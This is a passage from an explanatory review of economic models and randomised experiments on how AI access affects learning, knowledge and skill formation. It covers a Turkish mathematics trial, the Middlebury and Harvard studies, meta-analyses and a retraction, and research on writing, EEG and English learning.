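Whether this ends in collapse depends on how sharply people cut their effort when the reward falls. Economists call this the elasticity of effort, and here the critical value is 4. If general knowledge is already low and then halves, the effort needed to maintain it drops to a quarter. With an elasticity of 2, actual effort drops only to a half, so knowledge recovers. With an elasticity of 6, actual effort drops to an eighth, and knowledge falls towards zero.

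If the elasticity of effort with respect to its reward is above 4, a 10% fall in the reward cuts effort by more than a third, which is a large response. In that case, a society that starts with enough general knowledge can keep it until AI passes a certain accuracy, beyond which knowledge collapses regardless of the starting level. With an elasticity below 4, this collapse does not happen, but more accurate AI still reduces general knowledge and, beyond some point, leaves people worse off in the long run. The paper is purely theoretical and does not estimate the elasticity.

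The model's crucial assumption is that people produce general knowledge as a by-product of working on their own problems, and that AI does not replace this source. If AI makes discoveries itself, general knowledge no longer falls to zero. AI can already make discoveries where a computer can check the results, as in formal mathematics, but many fields have no such check. Better sharing of what people learn also makes collapse less likely, and AI might improve that sharing enough to outweigh the loss of effort. Minimum training standards, like those in medicine, help by limiting how far effort can fall. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model's cohorts are identical and never overlap, and argues that overlapping generations would change its conclusions about stability.

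Acemoglu and colleagues consider a policy in which a regulator blocks AI advice until general knowledge recovers and then permanently limits the advice's accuracy. A summary by the MIT Stone Center calls this two-phase policy generally necessary, but in the paper the ban is unnecessary if general knowledge starts high enough. Acemoglu and colleagues also judge policies by average welfare over an unlimited future, which gives no weight to harm done during a temporary ban, such as harm to patients who need the advice that year.

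### When sensible choices leave too little expertise

In the Spanish example, the office worker's decision to stop learning can be a loss to society. After AI translation cuts her extra pay, she stops at the basic level because fluency would leave her £2,500 worse off. Suppose her fluency would also be worth £3,000 to other people, perhaps because she would correct mistakes in translated safety instructions without being paid for it. Society as a whole would be £500 better off if she continued, but she has no reason to. A grant of between £2,500 and £3,000 would give her a reason and cost less than other people would gain. If nobody else would benefit, and her pay reflects what her Spanish is worth to her employer, society loses nothing when she stops.

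Such side benefits are easy to overlook when people learn on the job. *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics* (Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which workers learn by doing junior tasks and later become managers, who use AI to create new tasks. In the model, skills are useful across the industry, but each firm is too small to affect how much the industry's workers learn, so it ignores their learning when it automates. A single worker can't change the firm's decision by accepting lower pay. Afrouzi and colleagues point out that Garicano and Rayo's model has no such effect on outsiders, because whether training survives depends only on what the junior and the firm can gain from it.

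Afrouzi and colleagues find that when learning on the job matters enough, the same economy can settle into either of two states. In one, skilled managers keep creating work from which juniors can learn, and cheaper AI makes people better off. In the other, cheaper AI pushes the economy towards a "human-capital trap", in which firms automate all entry-level work and on-the-job learning stops. A general tax on AI could backfire, because it would also discourage managers from using AI to create new tasks. Afrouzi and colleagues instead propose taxing the profits from automation and subsidising the creation of new tasks at the same rate.

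Such a loss could go unnoticed for a long time. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, argues that societies have recovered from past technological change mainly through education, as each new generation learned the skills the changed economy needed. Data on AI use come mostly from skilled people applying what they already know, so we cannot tell from them whether newcomers are still acquiring those skills. Output figures could also mislead, since in Ide's example the economy produces more than it otherwise would for longer than a working lifetime before it starts to fall behind.

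## Experiments that test students after the AI is removed

Researchers can check whether newcomers still acquire a skill by letting some use AI while they study and then testing everyone without it. Several teams have run randomised trials of this kind, mostly with school pupils and university students. Some found that students with AI learned less, some that they learned more, and many found no clear difference.

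### A mathematics trial in Turkey

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) reports the best-known evidence of harm. In autumn 2023, the researchers ran four 90-minute mathematics sessions with nearly 1,000 pupils in about 50 classes at a large Turkish high school. The sessions covered about 15% of the term's curriculum in each of three year groups.

In each session, the teacher first went over a topic and solved examples on the board. The pupils then worked on practice problems and finally sat a closed-book exam without laptops. Each exam question closely resembled one of the practice problems. Both the practice and the exam counted towards the pupils' grades.

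Classes differed only in the help pupils had while practising. Some had just their textbook and notes. Others had laptops with GPT Base, a ChatGPT-like chat window that ran OpenAI's GPT-4 with short instructions to tutor the pupil and do as the pupil asked. The remaining classes had GPT Tutor, which used the same model, but the researchers also gave it the correct solution to each problem, a list of common mistakes, and instructions to give hints without revealing the full solution.

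The main analysis covers 839 pupils and excludes the honours classes, because the school assigns pupils at random only to its ordinary classes. The table shows average scores out of 100, based on the working-paper version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*. The score for each chatbot group is the textbook group's average plus the estimated effect of that chatbot.

| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score, without help |
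|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 (48% higher) | 26.7 (17% lower) |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 (127% higher) | 31.7 (no clear difference) |

The percentages look large partly because average scores were low. On the exam, pupils with GPT Base scored 5.4 marks lower out of 100 (0.19 SD) than pupils with a textbook. Pupils with GPT Tutor scored more than twice as high as the textbook group in practice, but no better on the exam. Both tools raised practice scores, so a teacher who saw only those scores would have concluded that both were working.

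The pupils were still learning these topics, so the result suggests less learning rather than a loss of skill. No group skipped the practice, so we can't tell whether practising with GPT Base was worse than not practising.

### Did the chatbot's mistakes do the damage?

GPT Base was correct in only 51% of attempts when the researchers gave it each of the 57 practice problems ten times. Pupils might therefore have done badly in the exam because they had picked up faulty methods from it.

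Bastani and colleagues tested whether GPT Base's faulty methods had misled pupils by comparing practice problems with the exam questions paired with them. If pupils had been misled, they should have done especially badly on exam questions that matched the problems GPT Base usually got wrong. The chatbot's logical errors lowered practice scores but had no detectable effect on the matching exam questions. The researchers conclude that most pupils copied the answers without following the reasoning, so they didn't learn the chatbot's methods, good or bad. The chat logs fit this explanation. Pupils with GPT Base mostly asked for the answer, whereas pupils with GPT Tutor sent more messages and, over the four sessions, increasingly tried the problems themselves.

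The evidence for copying is uncertain, though. In the same analysis, the estimated exam loss on problems that GPT Base always solved correctly is 3.5 marks, but the margin of error runs from a loss of about 9 marks to a gain of about 2, so there may have been no loss. GPT Tutor also differed from GPT Base in two ways, because it had the correct solutions and it withheld them from students. Either difference could explain why its users did not fall behind.

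Current models rarely make mistakes in school mathematics, so a repeat of the trial today might find a smaller loss. Pupils who copied would still skip the practice, but the solutions they read would usually be correct.

Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, said that he had not expected AI to harm learning and that the team had tested one tool with fairly simple instructions (Dolan, 2026, *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*). The trial took place in a single school when chatbots were still a novelty, and pupils took the exam straight after the practice. The pupils without AI also had no laptops, so any harm from laptop distraction would look like harm from the chatbots.

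### Gains at Middlebury College

Contractor and Reyes found a more favourable result among the 211 Middlebury undergraduates. Both groups used about 33 of their 35 minutes on average, so the comparison measures how much students learned in a given time. It doesn't cover students who use AI to finish early, and Contractor and Reyes warn against concluding that wider use of AI would raise learning overall.

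Students without AI averaged 56% on the first test and 50% a week later. Over that week, the lead of the students with access fell from 7.2 points (0.28 SD) to 3.9 points (0.21 SD). If access had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the later one about 7% of the time (p = 0.068), which just misses the usual 5% threshold. The true effect after a week could plausibly be anything from zero to 0.44 SD. The researchers hadn't told students to expect more tests, and no student reported studying the topic in between.

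The essay results went in the same direction. Graders who did not know which students had used AI rated the first essays of the group with access 0.34 SD higher. But detection software flagged 7% of the other group's text as AI-generated and 22 percentage points more in the group with access, so the higher marks could reflect the chatbot's writing. A week later, when everyone wrote without AI, the group that had had access was still 0.24 SD ahead (p = 0.083), most clearly in the use of evidence and examples. The second test and the second essay came from the same students, so they are not independent evidence.

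Cheating complicates the result of the first test. Proctors caught more rule-breaking among students with AI access (5.6 percentage points more), and more of these students later admitted to it (9.6 points more). Contractor and Reyes estimate that cheating accounts for between 17% and 22% of the gain. The effect falls only to 0.24 SD when students caught by proctors are excluded, but to 0.15 SD when those who confessed are excluded. Excluding students for something they did after getting access undoes some of the benefit of randomisation, so neither figure is ideal. On the second test, proctors saw no cheating and nobody admitted to any. The gain after a week is therefore more trustworthy, though the statistical evidence for it is weaker.

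Contractor and Reyes also compared students by what they used the chatbot for. Each figure in the table is the difference, in SD, from the students who had no AI.

| What students used AI for | Test at once | First essay, with AI | Test a week later | Essay a week later, alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations and feedback (46 students) | 0.34 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Explanations and some of the writing (20 students) | 0.58 | 0.89 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
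| Delegating the work (7 students) | 0.29 | 1.50 | −0.24 | −0.14 |

The pattern matches the prediction of the paper's model, but only seven students delegated everything, and their later scores are too uncertain to say that they learned less than students without AI. Another 20 students had the chatbot write part of their essays and also asked it for explanations. A week later, they did about as well as those who had asked only for explanations, which is hard to reconcile with the view that delegation always harms learning. Perhaps students who delegate learn enough if they also get explanations, but the estimate is rough because the group was so small.

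### Why the two trials might disagree

The Turkish pupils mostly asked for answers, while the Middlebury students mostly asked for explanations. The simplest account of the different results is that students learn from explanations and not from answers, but the tasks also differed. The pupils had just watched a teacher explain the topic and needed to practise solving problems, and copying an answer replaces that practice entirely. The undergraduates were reading about blockchain or gene editing for the first time, so an explanation gave them knowledge they lacked.

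Other differences between the two trials may also have mattered. The Middlebury students used GPT-4o, a later model than the one used in Turkey, on topics with plenty of written material. They were also strong students at a selective college where over 80% of students already used AI. We can't tell from these two trials which of the differences mattered.

### A longer delay and a purpose-built tutor

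In *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch* (2025), Barcaui randomly assigned 120 undergraduates to study with unrestricted ChatGPT or by traditional means, and gave them a surprise test 45 days later. The ChatGPT group averaged 57.5% and the traditional group 68.5%, a gap of 0.68 SD.

The loss in Barcaui's trial was much larger than the one in Turkey, while the Middlebury students still had a small gain after a week. People may forget what they learned with AI faster, as we would expect from research on retrieval practice if they had done less recalling. Or the students in Barcaui's trial may have learned less from the start. To tell these explanations apart, a trial would need to test students both immediately and after several weeks. The gain at Middlebury shrank over the week, but chance could easily explain the change.

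One of the best results for AI comes from a Harvard physics trial by Kestin and colleagues. The 194 students had one lesson with an AI tutor and another in an active-learning class, in consecutive weeks, and half started with the tutor. They took a test on their own after each lesson, and the typical gain was about twice as large with the tutor as in the class. The typical student spent 49 minutes on the AI lesson, compared with an hour in class.

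Kestin and colleagues gave the Harvard tutor step-by-step solutions and told it to reveal one step at a time, much as Bastani and colleagues did with GPT Tutor. Yet GPT Tutor produced no gain over a textbook. The most likely reason for the difference is that the Harvard tutor taught new material, whereas GPT Tutor helped with exercises after a teacher had explained the topic. Kestin and colleagues compared their tutor with active learning, which is a demanding comparison because active learning usually works better than lectures. They did not test an ordinary chatbot or retest students weeks later.

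### Better homework but no better exams

Most of these trials lasted an hour or two, but Chen, Judicke and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?*, followed 153 students through part of a mathematical proof course at Carnegie Mellon University. After the first midterm, the researchers gave 75 randomly chosen students two AI tools; the other 78 got them after the second midterm. One tool was a chatbot instructed to give hints instead of complete proof steps, although students who kept asking could get the steps. The other commented on proofs that students had already written.

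On the homework set between the two exams, students with the AI tools scored 2.56 points higher than those still waiting for them (p = 0.036). On the second midterm, which everyone took without AI, students with the tools averaged 70.0 and the others 71.5. After adjusting for first midterm scores, students with the tools scored an estimated 2.5 points lower, with a 95% interval from 5.6 points lower to 0.7 points higher. The researchers correctly report no significant difference, but the interval includes moderate losses and only very small gains, so the result is more discouraging for AI tutoring than that phrase suggests.

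The course allowed students to use any outside help with homework, so those who were waiting could still open ChatGPT. The trial therefore measured what these two tools added to whatever students were already using, not the effect of AI compared with no AI.

Once everyone had access to the chatbot, students scored about 3 points lower on the third midterm for every 100 extra messages they sent, after adjusting for their previous exam score and their confidence at the start of the study. Less confident students sent more messages. Chen and colleagues suspect that students were getting proof steps from the chatbot that they should have worked out themselves, and recommend against using an open-ended chatbot as a tutor.

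That recommendation goes further than the evidence. Students who are falling behind have more reason to ask for help, and an earlier exam score won't capture all of their difficulties. The randomised part of the trial can't separate the effects of the two tools, because students received both together. Some of the help was also poor. In one conversation, a student counting hands of cards used a method that missed some hands, and the chatbot wrongly said the method counted some too often.

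An earlier account of the same trial, *Generative AI alone may not be enough* (2025), reports no difference between the groups on the third midterm or the final exam either. Both groups had the tools by then, so those exams provide little evidence about the effect of having them.

### Changing how students use the same AI

If the way students use AI determines what they learn, steering them towards better uses should raise their scores. Microsoft's *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom* (2025), a review of the research, similarly warns that general-purpose tools "without scaffolding or other pedagogical guardrails" can harm critical thinking. Trials test the prediction about scores directly by randomly assigning students to different ways of using the same AI.

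Contractor and Reyes identify six such trials, by Bastani, Gallegos, Hou, Kreijkes, Bassner, Franco and their teams. The Hou trial is not the paper on adaptive tutors described earlier. The table shows the difference in later test scores between students whose AI use the researchers steered and students who used the AI as they liked.

| Trial | How the researchers steered students | Gain from steering |
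|---|---|---|
| Hou | A structured sequence of prompts | 0.78 SD |
| Gallegos | Written guidance | 0.22 SD |
| Bastani | A tutor that withheld answers | 0.18 SD |
| Kreijkes | A requirement to take notes | 0.13 to 0.14 SD |
| Bassner | A tutor that gave hints | No clear gain |
| Franco | Written guidance | No clear gain |

These figures do not show whether students did better than they would have without AI. In the Turkish trial, the 0.18 SD is the harm that GPT Tutor avoided, and pupils who used it did only as well as those who had a textbook.

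Hou and colleagues did find a gain over having no AI. They had 95 undergraduates review construction engineering material with lecture slides alone, with an AI assistant as well, or with the assistant and a structured way of prompting it. Students who used the assistant freely scored only 0.09 SD above the slides-only group, while those with the structured prompts scored 0.86 SD above it. An effect that large needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it, because the study had so few students, divided among three groups.

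Kreijkes and colleagues studied reading comprehension in secondary-school pupils. Pupils who took notes and used AI did slightly better than those who used only AI. The note-taking itself may have produced the benefit, since it makes readers select and rephrase material even without AI.

The Franco trial is the hardest to reconcile with the idea that good advice is enough. At the University of Nottingham, 572 students had a 15-minute lesson in Esperanto and then practiced for about 20 minutes. Some could only browse the web, some had ChatGPT, and some had ChatGPT with brief advice on how to learn from it. Students who received the advice pasted fewer questions into the chatbot. But on a test without AI, they scored 0.12 SD below the web-only group, while students with ChatGPT alone scored 0.04 SD above that group. Neither difference was distinguishable from zero.

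In the same trial, students who pasted most heavily scored below the average for students without AI, but advice that reduced pasting did not raise scores. Heavy pasters may have scored lower because they were less interested in Esperanto, or pasting may harm learning and the advice changed habits too little to affect scores in 20 minutes. Students with AI also attempted fewer practice questions, so any gain from explanations may have come with a loss of practice.

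Bassner and colleagues gave programming students at the Technical University of Munich a 90-minute Java exercise. Some had Iris, a tutor that gives hints, some had unrestricted ChatGPT, and some had no AI. Both AI groups did better on the exercise, but their gains on a supervised test were no larger than those of the group without AI. Gains were 0.07 SD smaller with Iris and 0.01 SD smaller with ChatGPT, and both differences were indistinguishable from zero. This counts against the theory of scaffolding, because hints did no better than complete answers. It doesn't support the erosion hypothesis either, because ChatGPT did no detectable harm. However, the analysis covers only 275 of the 452 randomised students, and the missing students may have differed between the groups.

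A trial by Fischer and colleagues in Berlin varied when students could use an AI tutor. The 334 university students studied two excerpts from an economics textbook. Some had the tutor throughout, some could use it only after ten minutes of reading on their own, and some had only the text. Students with unrestricted access scored 0.34 SD above the text-only group. Those who had to wait scored 0.13 SD above it, a difference that could be due to chance. If an initial effort makes later help more useful, the delayed tutor should have worked best, but ten minutes of reading may not be the kind of effort that helps. Trying to solve a problem or recall an answer first is closer to what researchers on retrieval practice recommend.

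Steering how students used AI raised scores in four of the six trials, which is reasonable evidence that the way they use it matters. What schools should do is less clear. Franco and colleagues found no benefit from written advice, while Gallegos found a gain of 0.22 SD, so telling students to use AI well is not a dependable remedy. Tools that withhold answers produced better results than ordinary ones in Turkey but not in Munich.

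### The average over fourteen studies

Contractor and Reyes also pooled 14 randomised studies, leaving out their own, to estimate how access to AI affects students' scores on tests taken without it. Access raised scores by an average of 0.19 SD (95% interval 0.08 to 0.29), enough to move a student from the middle of a group to above about 58% of it. So the experiments as a whole do not support the claim that giving students AI usually makes them learn less.

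The average covers very different results, as the table shows. All the effects are in SD, compared with students who had no AI.

| Students and subject | Number of students | Effect on a test without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Turkish school pupils, mathematics | 839 | −0.19 (ordinary chatbot), −0.01 (guided tutor) |
| Munich students, programming | 275 | −0.01 (ChatGPT), −0.07 (hint-giving tutor) |
| Chinese medical interns, children's heart disease | 77 | −0.07 |
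| Nottingham students, Esperanto | 572 | 0.04 (ChatGPT), −0.12 (with advice) |
| Chinese school pupils, physics | 349 | 0.03 to 0.21 |
| Beginners aged 10 to 17, programming | 69 | −0.05 at once, 0.41 a week later |
| Undergraduates, construction engineering | 95 | 0.09 (free use), 0.86 (structured prompts) |
| Berlin students, economics | 334 | 0.34 (tutor throughout), 0.13 (delayed tutor) |
| Nigerian school pupils, English | 759 | 0.24 (English test), 0.21 (school exam) |
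| Sierra Leonean school pupils, mathematics | 1,423 | 0.26 |
| German students, programming | 176 | 0.25 and 0.42 (two experiments) |
| Chinese medical students, orthopaedics | 110 | 0.40 |
| Cypriot dental students, radiation biology | 70 | 0.52 |
| Chinese dental students, practical skills | 187 | 0.67 |

Pooling hides most of what a teacher would want to know. Each study enters the calculation once, so the results for the ordinary chatbot and the guided tutor in Turkey become a single, slightly negative number, and those for free use and structured prompts in the construction study become a single positive one. The main finding of both studies is the difference between the tools.

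The interval from 0.08 to 0.29 describes the uncertainty about the average effect, and a particular school could easily see an effect outside it. Most of the studies in the table found effects outside it, partly because small trials give noisy results.

Small trials also produced most of the largest gains. The unweighted average effect in the four studies with more than 500 students is about 0.09 SD, roughly half the pooled estimate of 0.19 SD. This calculation is crude, and the small trials differ in other ways, since many involve medical or dental students. But researchers are more likely to publish a small trial when it finds an effect, and if that happened here, the true average is below the pooled estimate.

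The studies also differed in what students without AI did and in how AI was used. The medical interns without ChatGPT had bedside teaching on the same cases, and both groups scored near the maximum, so the study could hardly have detected a benefit from AI. The Cypriot dental students without AI searched the literature. In Sierra Leone, teachers built an AI tutor into half of their weekly lessons for eight weeks, which is very different from pupils using a chatbot on their own.

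The average also depends on which studies were included. Contractor and Reyes required a comparison group that received neither AI nor other special help, which rules out the Harvard trial with its large gain. Their fourteen studies don't include Barcaui's trial, which found a large loss, or the Carnegie Mellon course. Few of the studies tested students after a delay, so the pooled figure mostly measures what students knew soon after studying.

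*Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* (2026), a separate meta-analysis, looked for characteristics that could explain why results differ, but found no significant differences by discipline, type of test, length of study, kind of task, AI platform or model version. Broad categories and noisy studies can hide real differences, so AI may still work better in some settings than in others. The categories also don't capture whether students asked for answers or explanations.

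### A retracted meta-analysis

A much larger estimate circulated for nearly a year. In May 2025, Jin Wang and Wenxiang Fan of Hangzhou Normal University published *The effect of ChatGPT on students' learning performance, learning perception, and higher-order thinking* in *Humanities and Social Sciences Communications*. They combined 51 studies and reported that ChatGPT improved learning performance by 0.87 SD, more than four times the estimate from the 14 trials above.

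The journal retracted the paper on 22 April 2026. Its *Retraction Note*, as quoted by NEPC, a US education policy centre, cites "concerns regarding discrepancies in the meta-analysis". The editor concluded that these problems undermined confidence in the analysis and its conclusions. The note does not specify the discrepancies, so readers can't work out a corrected estimate. The retraction removes one piece of evidence that ChatGPT helps, but does not show that ChatGPT is ineffective.

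The retracted paper appeared in *Humanities and Social Sciences Communications*, which has the same publisher as *Nature*. 404 Media named the wrong journal in its headline, *'Nature' Retracts Paper on the Benefits of ChatGPT in Education*. The meta-analysis by Deng and colleagues, which also estimated ChatGPT's effect on student performance, is a different paper.

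## Experiments on writing and foreign languages

We can learn little from averages over many subjects about writing and foreign languages, the two skills that chatbots seem most likely to make unnecessary. Only one of three prominent experiments on writing tested unassisted writing with enough people to be informative.

### Learning from a good cover letter

Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Coach not crutch*, ran three experiments with about 7,200 adults recruited online. Everyone first edited a badly written job application letter and read a short lesson on five principles of professional writing, such as using fewer words and making the text easy to read. Groups then practised on another letter in different ways. Finally, everyone had seven minutes to rewrite a new letter without AI and with copying and pasting disabled.

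In the first experiment, one group practised with a tool that instantly rewrote the letter according to the five principles, one practised alone, and one did not practise. On the unassisted test, the AI group scored 0.38 SD higher than the group that practised alone, so the average person in the AI group did better than about 65% of those who practised alone. A day later, the gap was 0.41 SD. The paper reports a return rate of 87% for this second test, but its chart of the results covers only 1,294 of the original 2,238 people.

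Practising alone was a weak comparison for the tool, because it taught people almost nothing. The next day, those who had practised alone wrote no better than those who had skipped practice (a difference of 0.05 SD, well within chance). They had spent about four minutes rewriting a letter with no good version to compare it with.

The AI group did less work, typing about a quarter as many keystrokes. If learning depended only on effort, they would have learned less. When Lira and colleagues described the experiment to 150 other people, 65% predicted that people would learn more by practising alone.

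Another of the experiments suggests why they were wrong. One group only read the tool's rewritten version of the practice letter and could not edit it. On the unassisted test, this group did as well as people who had practised with the tool, and 0.37 SD better than people who had practised alone. They kept this lead the next day. People therefore learned from reading the example, and editing it added no measurable benefit.

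Advice such as "make reading easy" is hard to apply without seeing an example. In the paper's illustration of the tool, the original letter begins with a sentence of about 60 words on the applicant's experience, skills and passion for customer service. The tool's version has two short sentences and a list of three strengths. Someone who compares the two learns what to look for in the next letter.

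A teacher could have handed out the same example, though. The example-only group read an improved version of a letter the researchers supplied, not of their own writing, so personal tailoring cannot explain what they learned. AI's advantage is that it can produce such an example for almost any text on request.

In the remaining experiment, people wrote a draft alone and revised it the next day with the AI tool, with web search, or with comments and a rewrite from a professional editor. The editors had 25 years' experience on average. On the final test, the AI group scored 0.46 SD above the web-search group and 0.20 SD above the editor group. But the scores measured how closely each letter followed the five principles that the tool was built to apply. When other people compared pairs of letters and chose which applicant to interview, letters from the AI and editor groups did equally well.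 In the first experiment, readers making the same kind of choice picked letters from the AI group 54% of the time and letters by people who had practised alone 50% of the time, so they noticed an improvement, but it was small.

People who had practised with AI learned more than those who had practised alone, but they did not think they had. This counts against the idea that AI gives learners an illusion of mastery, at least after a few minutes' use.

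The skill in these experiments was also narrow. Most participants had degrees and could already write, and they were learning to apply five rules to a standard kind of letter. Lira and colleagues caution that in mathematics or programming, a finished answer often doesn't show how to reach it. That may also be true of an argumentative essay, because the reader doesn't see the arguments the writer rejected. Still, the Middlebury students who had been given AI wrote slightly better essays without it a week later, though that difference could be due to chance.

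### Better essays and "metacognitive laziness"

Fan and colleagues studied a longer and harder task, but did not test how well students wrote without AI afterward. Their 117 university students, all writing in English as a second language, spent two hours reading about education and drafting an essay on what it might look like in 2035, then had an hour to revise it. For the revision, they were randomly assigned to four groups: 35 could use ChatGPT, 25 could chat with an expert in academic writing, 27 could use software that checked their writing, and 30 had no extra help.

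Essays in the ChatGPT group improved by about two marks more than those in each of the other groups, including the group with the expert. The researchers had told the chatbot to advise students and not to write for them, but some students got it to produce sentences and pasted them into their essays. All the students had the marking scheme, and Fan and colleagues suspect that ChatGPT was especially good at helping students meet it.

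Within a day, the students took two ten-question tests. One was on AI in education, the subject of some of their reading. The other was on AI in healthcare, to see whether they could apply what they had learned to another subject. The groups did not differ clearly on either test, but with about 30 students in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate gain or loss. Both tests measured knowledge, so they don't show whether the students' writing had improved or worsened.

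ChatGPT did not reduce the students' motivation either. Their average rating for interest and enjoyment was 3.5 out of 5 with ChatGPT and 3.3 with no help, a difference that chance could easily explain. The groups also gave similar ratings for effort, competence and pressure.

Fan and colleagues based the term "metacognitive laziness" on their analysis of students' clicks and keystrokes. Students with ChatGPT kept moving between the chatbot and their text, while those with the human expert more often went back to the reading or the instructions. But the ChatGPT group consulted the instructions and marking scheme more than students with no help did, and planned and monitored their work about as often as those students. The evidence for laziness is therefore weak, and the researchers acknowledge that they had no established measure of it.

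The students in the experiment used ChatGPT for a single hour, and their motivation did not fall. Later writers have sometimes claimed more than it showed. *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI* (2026) cites the experiment as evidence that frequent use of AI can foster metacognitive laziness, and says that handing over planning and checking to AI can reduce intrinsic motivation.

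### What brain recordings can show

Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025), in *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, recorded people's brain activity while they wrote essays. They randomly assigned 54 students and recent graduates from the Boston area to three groups of 18, which wrote with ChatGPT, with web search but no AI, or with no tools. Each person wrote three essays, in separate 20-minute sessions. The paper's subtitle refers to "cognitive debt", the idea that using AI saves effort now but leaves people thinking less well later.

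After each essay, the researchers asked the writers to quote a sentence from it. In the first session, none of the 18 ChatGPT users could do so correctly, compared with 15 of the 18 who had used web search and 16 of the 18 who had written alone. This became one of the paper's main findings, but the gap shrank once people knew the question was coming. Among the ChatGPT users, 14 quoted correctly in the second session and 12 in the third, compared with 16 people in each of the other groups both times. People in the picture-copying experiments also remembered more when they expected a test.

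Forgetting the wording of an essay is also different from being unable to write one. The researchers also asked people to summarise their arguments, which would have been a better measure of understanding. *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Stanković, Hirche and colleagues, 2026) points out that the original paper does not report the results.

Participants wore a headset with 32 electrodes that recorded the brain's electrical activity at the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG). The researchers estimated how strongly the signal at one electrode predicted the signal at another shortly afterwards. They call this *connectivity*, but it is a statistical relationship between signals and does not mean that anyone's brain had been rewired. They calculated it separately for slow and fast brain waves and counted the links that were significantly stronger in one group than in another.

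| Type of brain wave | Links stronger when writing alone | Links stronger with ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Delta (slowest) | 78 | 31 |
| Theta | 65 | 29 |
| Alpha | 79 | 42 |
| Beta (fastest) | 49 | 58 |

According to the abstract, connectivity was weakest with ChatGPT, but for beta waves more links were stronger in the ChatGPT group. According to the text, no beta link was stronger with ChatGPT, which contradicts the paper's appendix.

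The counts are also hard to interpret. There were 1,024 possible links for each type of wave, so about 51 would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance even if the groups did not differ. Stanković and colleagues found the paper's account of how it corrected for this too unclear to check. They also calculated that a study of this design would need about 159 participants to detect a medium-sized effect reliably.

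Even if larger studies confirm the pattern, it would show only that people's brains were doing something different while they wrote, which is expected because reading and editing a chatbot's paragraphs is a different activity from composing one's own. Lower connectivity also doesn't necessarily mean less learning. Kosmyna and colleagues suggest that the lower connectivity of ChatGPT users in a later session could mean that their brains had become more efficient at a familiar task.

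A better test of cognitive debt came in an optional fourth session, when 18 people switched conditions and wrote again on a topic they had already covered. Nine of them had used ChatGPT in the first three sessions and now wrote without tools. Their connectivity was lower than the no-tools group's peak in its later sessions, which the paper treats as a sign of under-engagement. But it was higher than that group's connectivity in its first session, when its members were also writing without tools in the laboratory for the first time.

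The nine former ChatGPT users also did well on the behavioural measures. Teachers gave their unaided essays high marks, and seven of the nine could quote from them correctly, whereas only one of the nine people who had switched to ChatGPT could do so. Elsewhere the paper reports the opposite recall result, a contradiction that Stanković and colleagues also noticed. If the detailed results are right, people struggled to quote what ChatGPT had written but recovered as soon as they wrote for themselves, which is the opposite of what we would expect from a lasting debt. But nine volunteers returning to old topics are too few to establish this.

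In *FAQ for "Your Brain on ChatGPT"*, Kosmyna and Hauptmann (2025) ask journalists not to say that AI makes people "dumb" or causes "brain rot". But the phrase "a likely decrease in learning skills" in the abstract of *Your Brain on ChatGPT* goes well beyond what the experiment measured.

### Learning English with a chatbot

In *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues (2025) tested a chatbot as an English tutor in Nigeria. For six weeks, first-year senior secondary pupils practised after school with Microsoft Copilot, which ran on GPT-4. The World Bank, which published the study, describes very low achievement in secondary schools as a common problem in developing countries, so the pupils had plenty of room to improve.

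*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* reports a gain of 0.31 SD on a test that covered English, knowledge of AI and digital skills. Pupils could have picked up some of the AI knowledge and digital skills by using the chatbot. The gains of 0.24 SD in English alone and 0.21 SD on the school exam are better measures of language skill, and the exam result makes it less likely that pupils had merely learned to answer the researchers' questions.

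San Martin and Sajid (2025) reran the analysis for the World Bank and reproduced every table and figure. That makes a calculation error unlikely, but rerunning the analysis does not test whether the programme would work in other schools.

Pupils in the comparison group had no equivalent after-school help, so some of the gain may have come from spending more time on English. The trial therefore supports adding such sessions where pupils would otherwise get no extra help, but it doesn't show that Copilot taught better than a teacher would have in the same hours. In the Nottingham Esperanto trial, where practice time was equal, ChatGPT made no clear difference.

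Fan and colleagues also describe an experiment in which Song and Song gave learners of English a writing test in the style of IELTS, an exam that many universities use for admission. Learners who had studied with ChatGPT's help did better in organisation, coherence, grammar and vocabulary. This test comes closer to measuring writing skill than the essay marks in Fan's own study, where students revised their essays with the chatbot open.

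Speaking is different because the learner has to understand and reply within seconds. Fan and colleagues also mention a 2017 experiment by Fryer and colleagues, in which human partners kept learners more interested in speaking tasks than chatbots did. Chatbots were far worse at conversation then, and the experiment measured interest rather than fluency. Current chatbots may hold learners' interest better, and a shy learner might speak more to a machine than to a person.

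### Years of use and fluency

All these experiments were short compared with the time it takes to become a good writer or learn a language. The table shows how long people used AI and what they could do afterwards without it.

| Experiment | Time with AI | Writing or language test without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Lira and colleagues, first experiment | About 4 minutes | A cover letter at once and another a day later |
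| Fan and colleagues | Up to 1 hour | None after the help ended |
| Kosmyna and colleagues | Up to 1 hour in total, over three sessions | One essay by nine people, at a later session |
| De Simone and colleagues | Six weeks of after-school sessions | English test and school exam after the programme |

Lira and colleagues raise the possibility that longer use of AI could bring diminishing or negative returns. Someone may learn a lot from seeing one good cover letter, but by the fiftieth she may have nothing left to learn and may have stopped writing her own. They also mention a more hopeful case, the board game Go, in which human players' moves became better and more original after AI surpassed them. However, Go players still have to play their own games, whereas someone who uses AI for every email may never write one alone.

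These experiments also did not measure skill loss, because none followed people who could already write well or speak a second language through years of reliance on AI. A person who used to write reports and now only edits a chatbot's drafts might lose some of her ability to plan a report, or she might keep it by judging and correcting the drafts. The cover-letter experiments cannot distinguish these possibilities, because they tested whether people could learn a few new rules.

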